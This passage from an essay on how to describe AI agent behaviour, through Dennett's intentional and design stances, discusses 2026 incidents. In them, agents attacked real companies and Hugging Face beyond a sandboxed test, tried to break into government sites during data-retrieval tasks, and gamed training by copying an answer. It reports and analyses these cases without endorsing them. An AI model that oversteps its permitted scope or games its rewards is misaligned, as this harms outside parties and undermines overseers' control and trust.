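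Even "sacrificed", which sounds like the least plausible of Patel's terms, could be accurate if agents regularly did things that ended their own runs and helped the other agents, a pattern somebody could count. His speculation about the frustration they "felt" adds no information beyond "they kept trying", and "brave comrades" adds none either. One agent did write "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice", but the words alone are poor evidence, as with the model that wrote about not mentioning something.

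Olson points out that a scientist could describe a virus in Patel's style. Biologists say that viruses "evade" the immune system, and the word is useful. It hasn't led anyone to think that a virus could be legally responsible for what it does, perhaps because viruses don't produce sentences about their feelings.

How much a word like "trying" has to explain about an AI's behavior depends on what people had asked for, which varied a great deal in the incidents of 2026. *Google agents attack outside companies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that a model had breached outside companies three times in May. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) recounts a New York Times report of attempts by OpenAI's agents on government and university websites.

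| Incident | What people had told the agents to do | What nobody had told them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Google's tests | Attack a fictional company | Attack real companies |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Attack systems within an isolated test | Leave the test and attack Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents and public websites | Carry out simple data-retrieval tasks | Try to break into anything |

In Google's case, "the model followed its instructions and hit the wrong target" explains most of what happened, and an engineer told that the model "went rogue" would look for the wrong fault. Tests by Irregular, a contractor that builds imitation networks for AI companies, seem similar. Centers (2026) reports in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* that some of those networks were connected to the real internet. Anil Seth said of a case at Anthropic that the agents "were just doing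 exactly what human beings told them to do".

Seth's sentence doesn't fit the last row of the table, because a person who asks for data isn't asking for a break-in. We can predict the agents' behavior there quite well by saying that "the agents will try forbidden routes when the permitted ones don't work", but not by describing only their instructions. In an interview that the AI Now Institute published, Heidy Khlaaf calls it a "convenient framing" for OpenAI that its models have "autonomy or intent where it doesn't exist". She is right that basic engineering could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But if autonomy means doing things that nobody specified, these agents plainly had some, and a company that denied it would take fewer precautions.

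Dennett noticed that the right stance also depends on who is speaking. Someone playing against a computer does best with the intentional stance, but someone redesigning it needs the design stance. Hugging Face was in the opponent's position when its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that "an autonomous AI agent system" had driven the intrusion. The company didn't yet know whose agents they were, so it could only describe what they did.

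OpenAI designed the models. It couldn't have predicted each move from the design, any more than the chess programmers could, but it knew what it had trained the models to do and which safeguards were off. In July it called the agents "hyperfocused", which helps other companies understand what it is like to face them. Its August report describes the training. During one training run, when the tools that agents were supposed to use weren't working, the agents increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings instead. In one example, an agent got hold of the program it was meant to recreate and copied the answer, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding.
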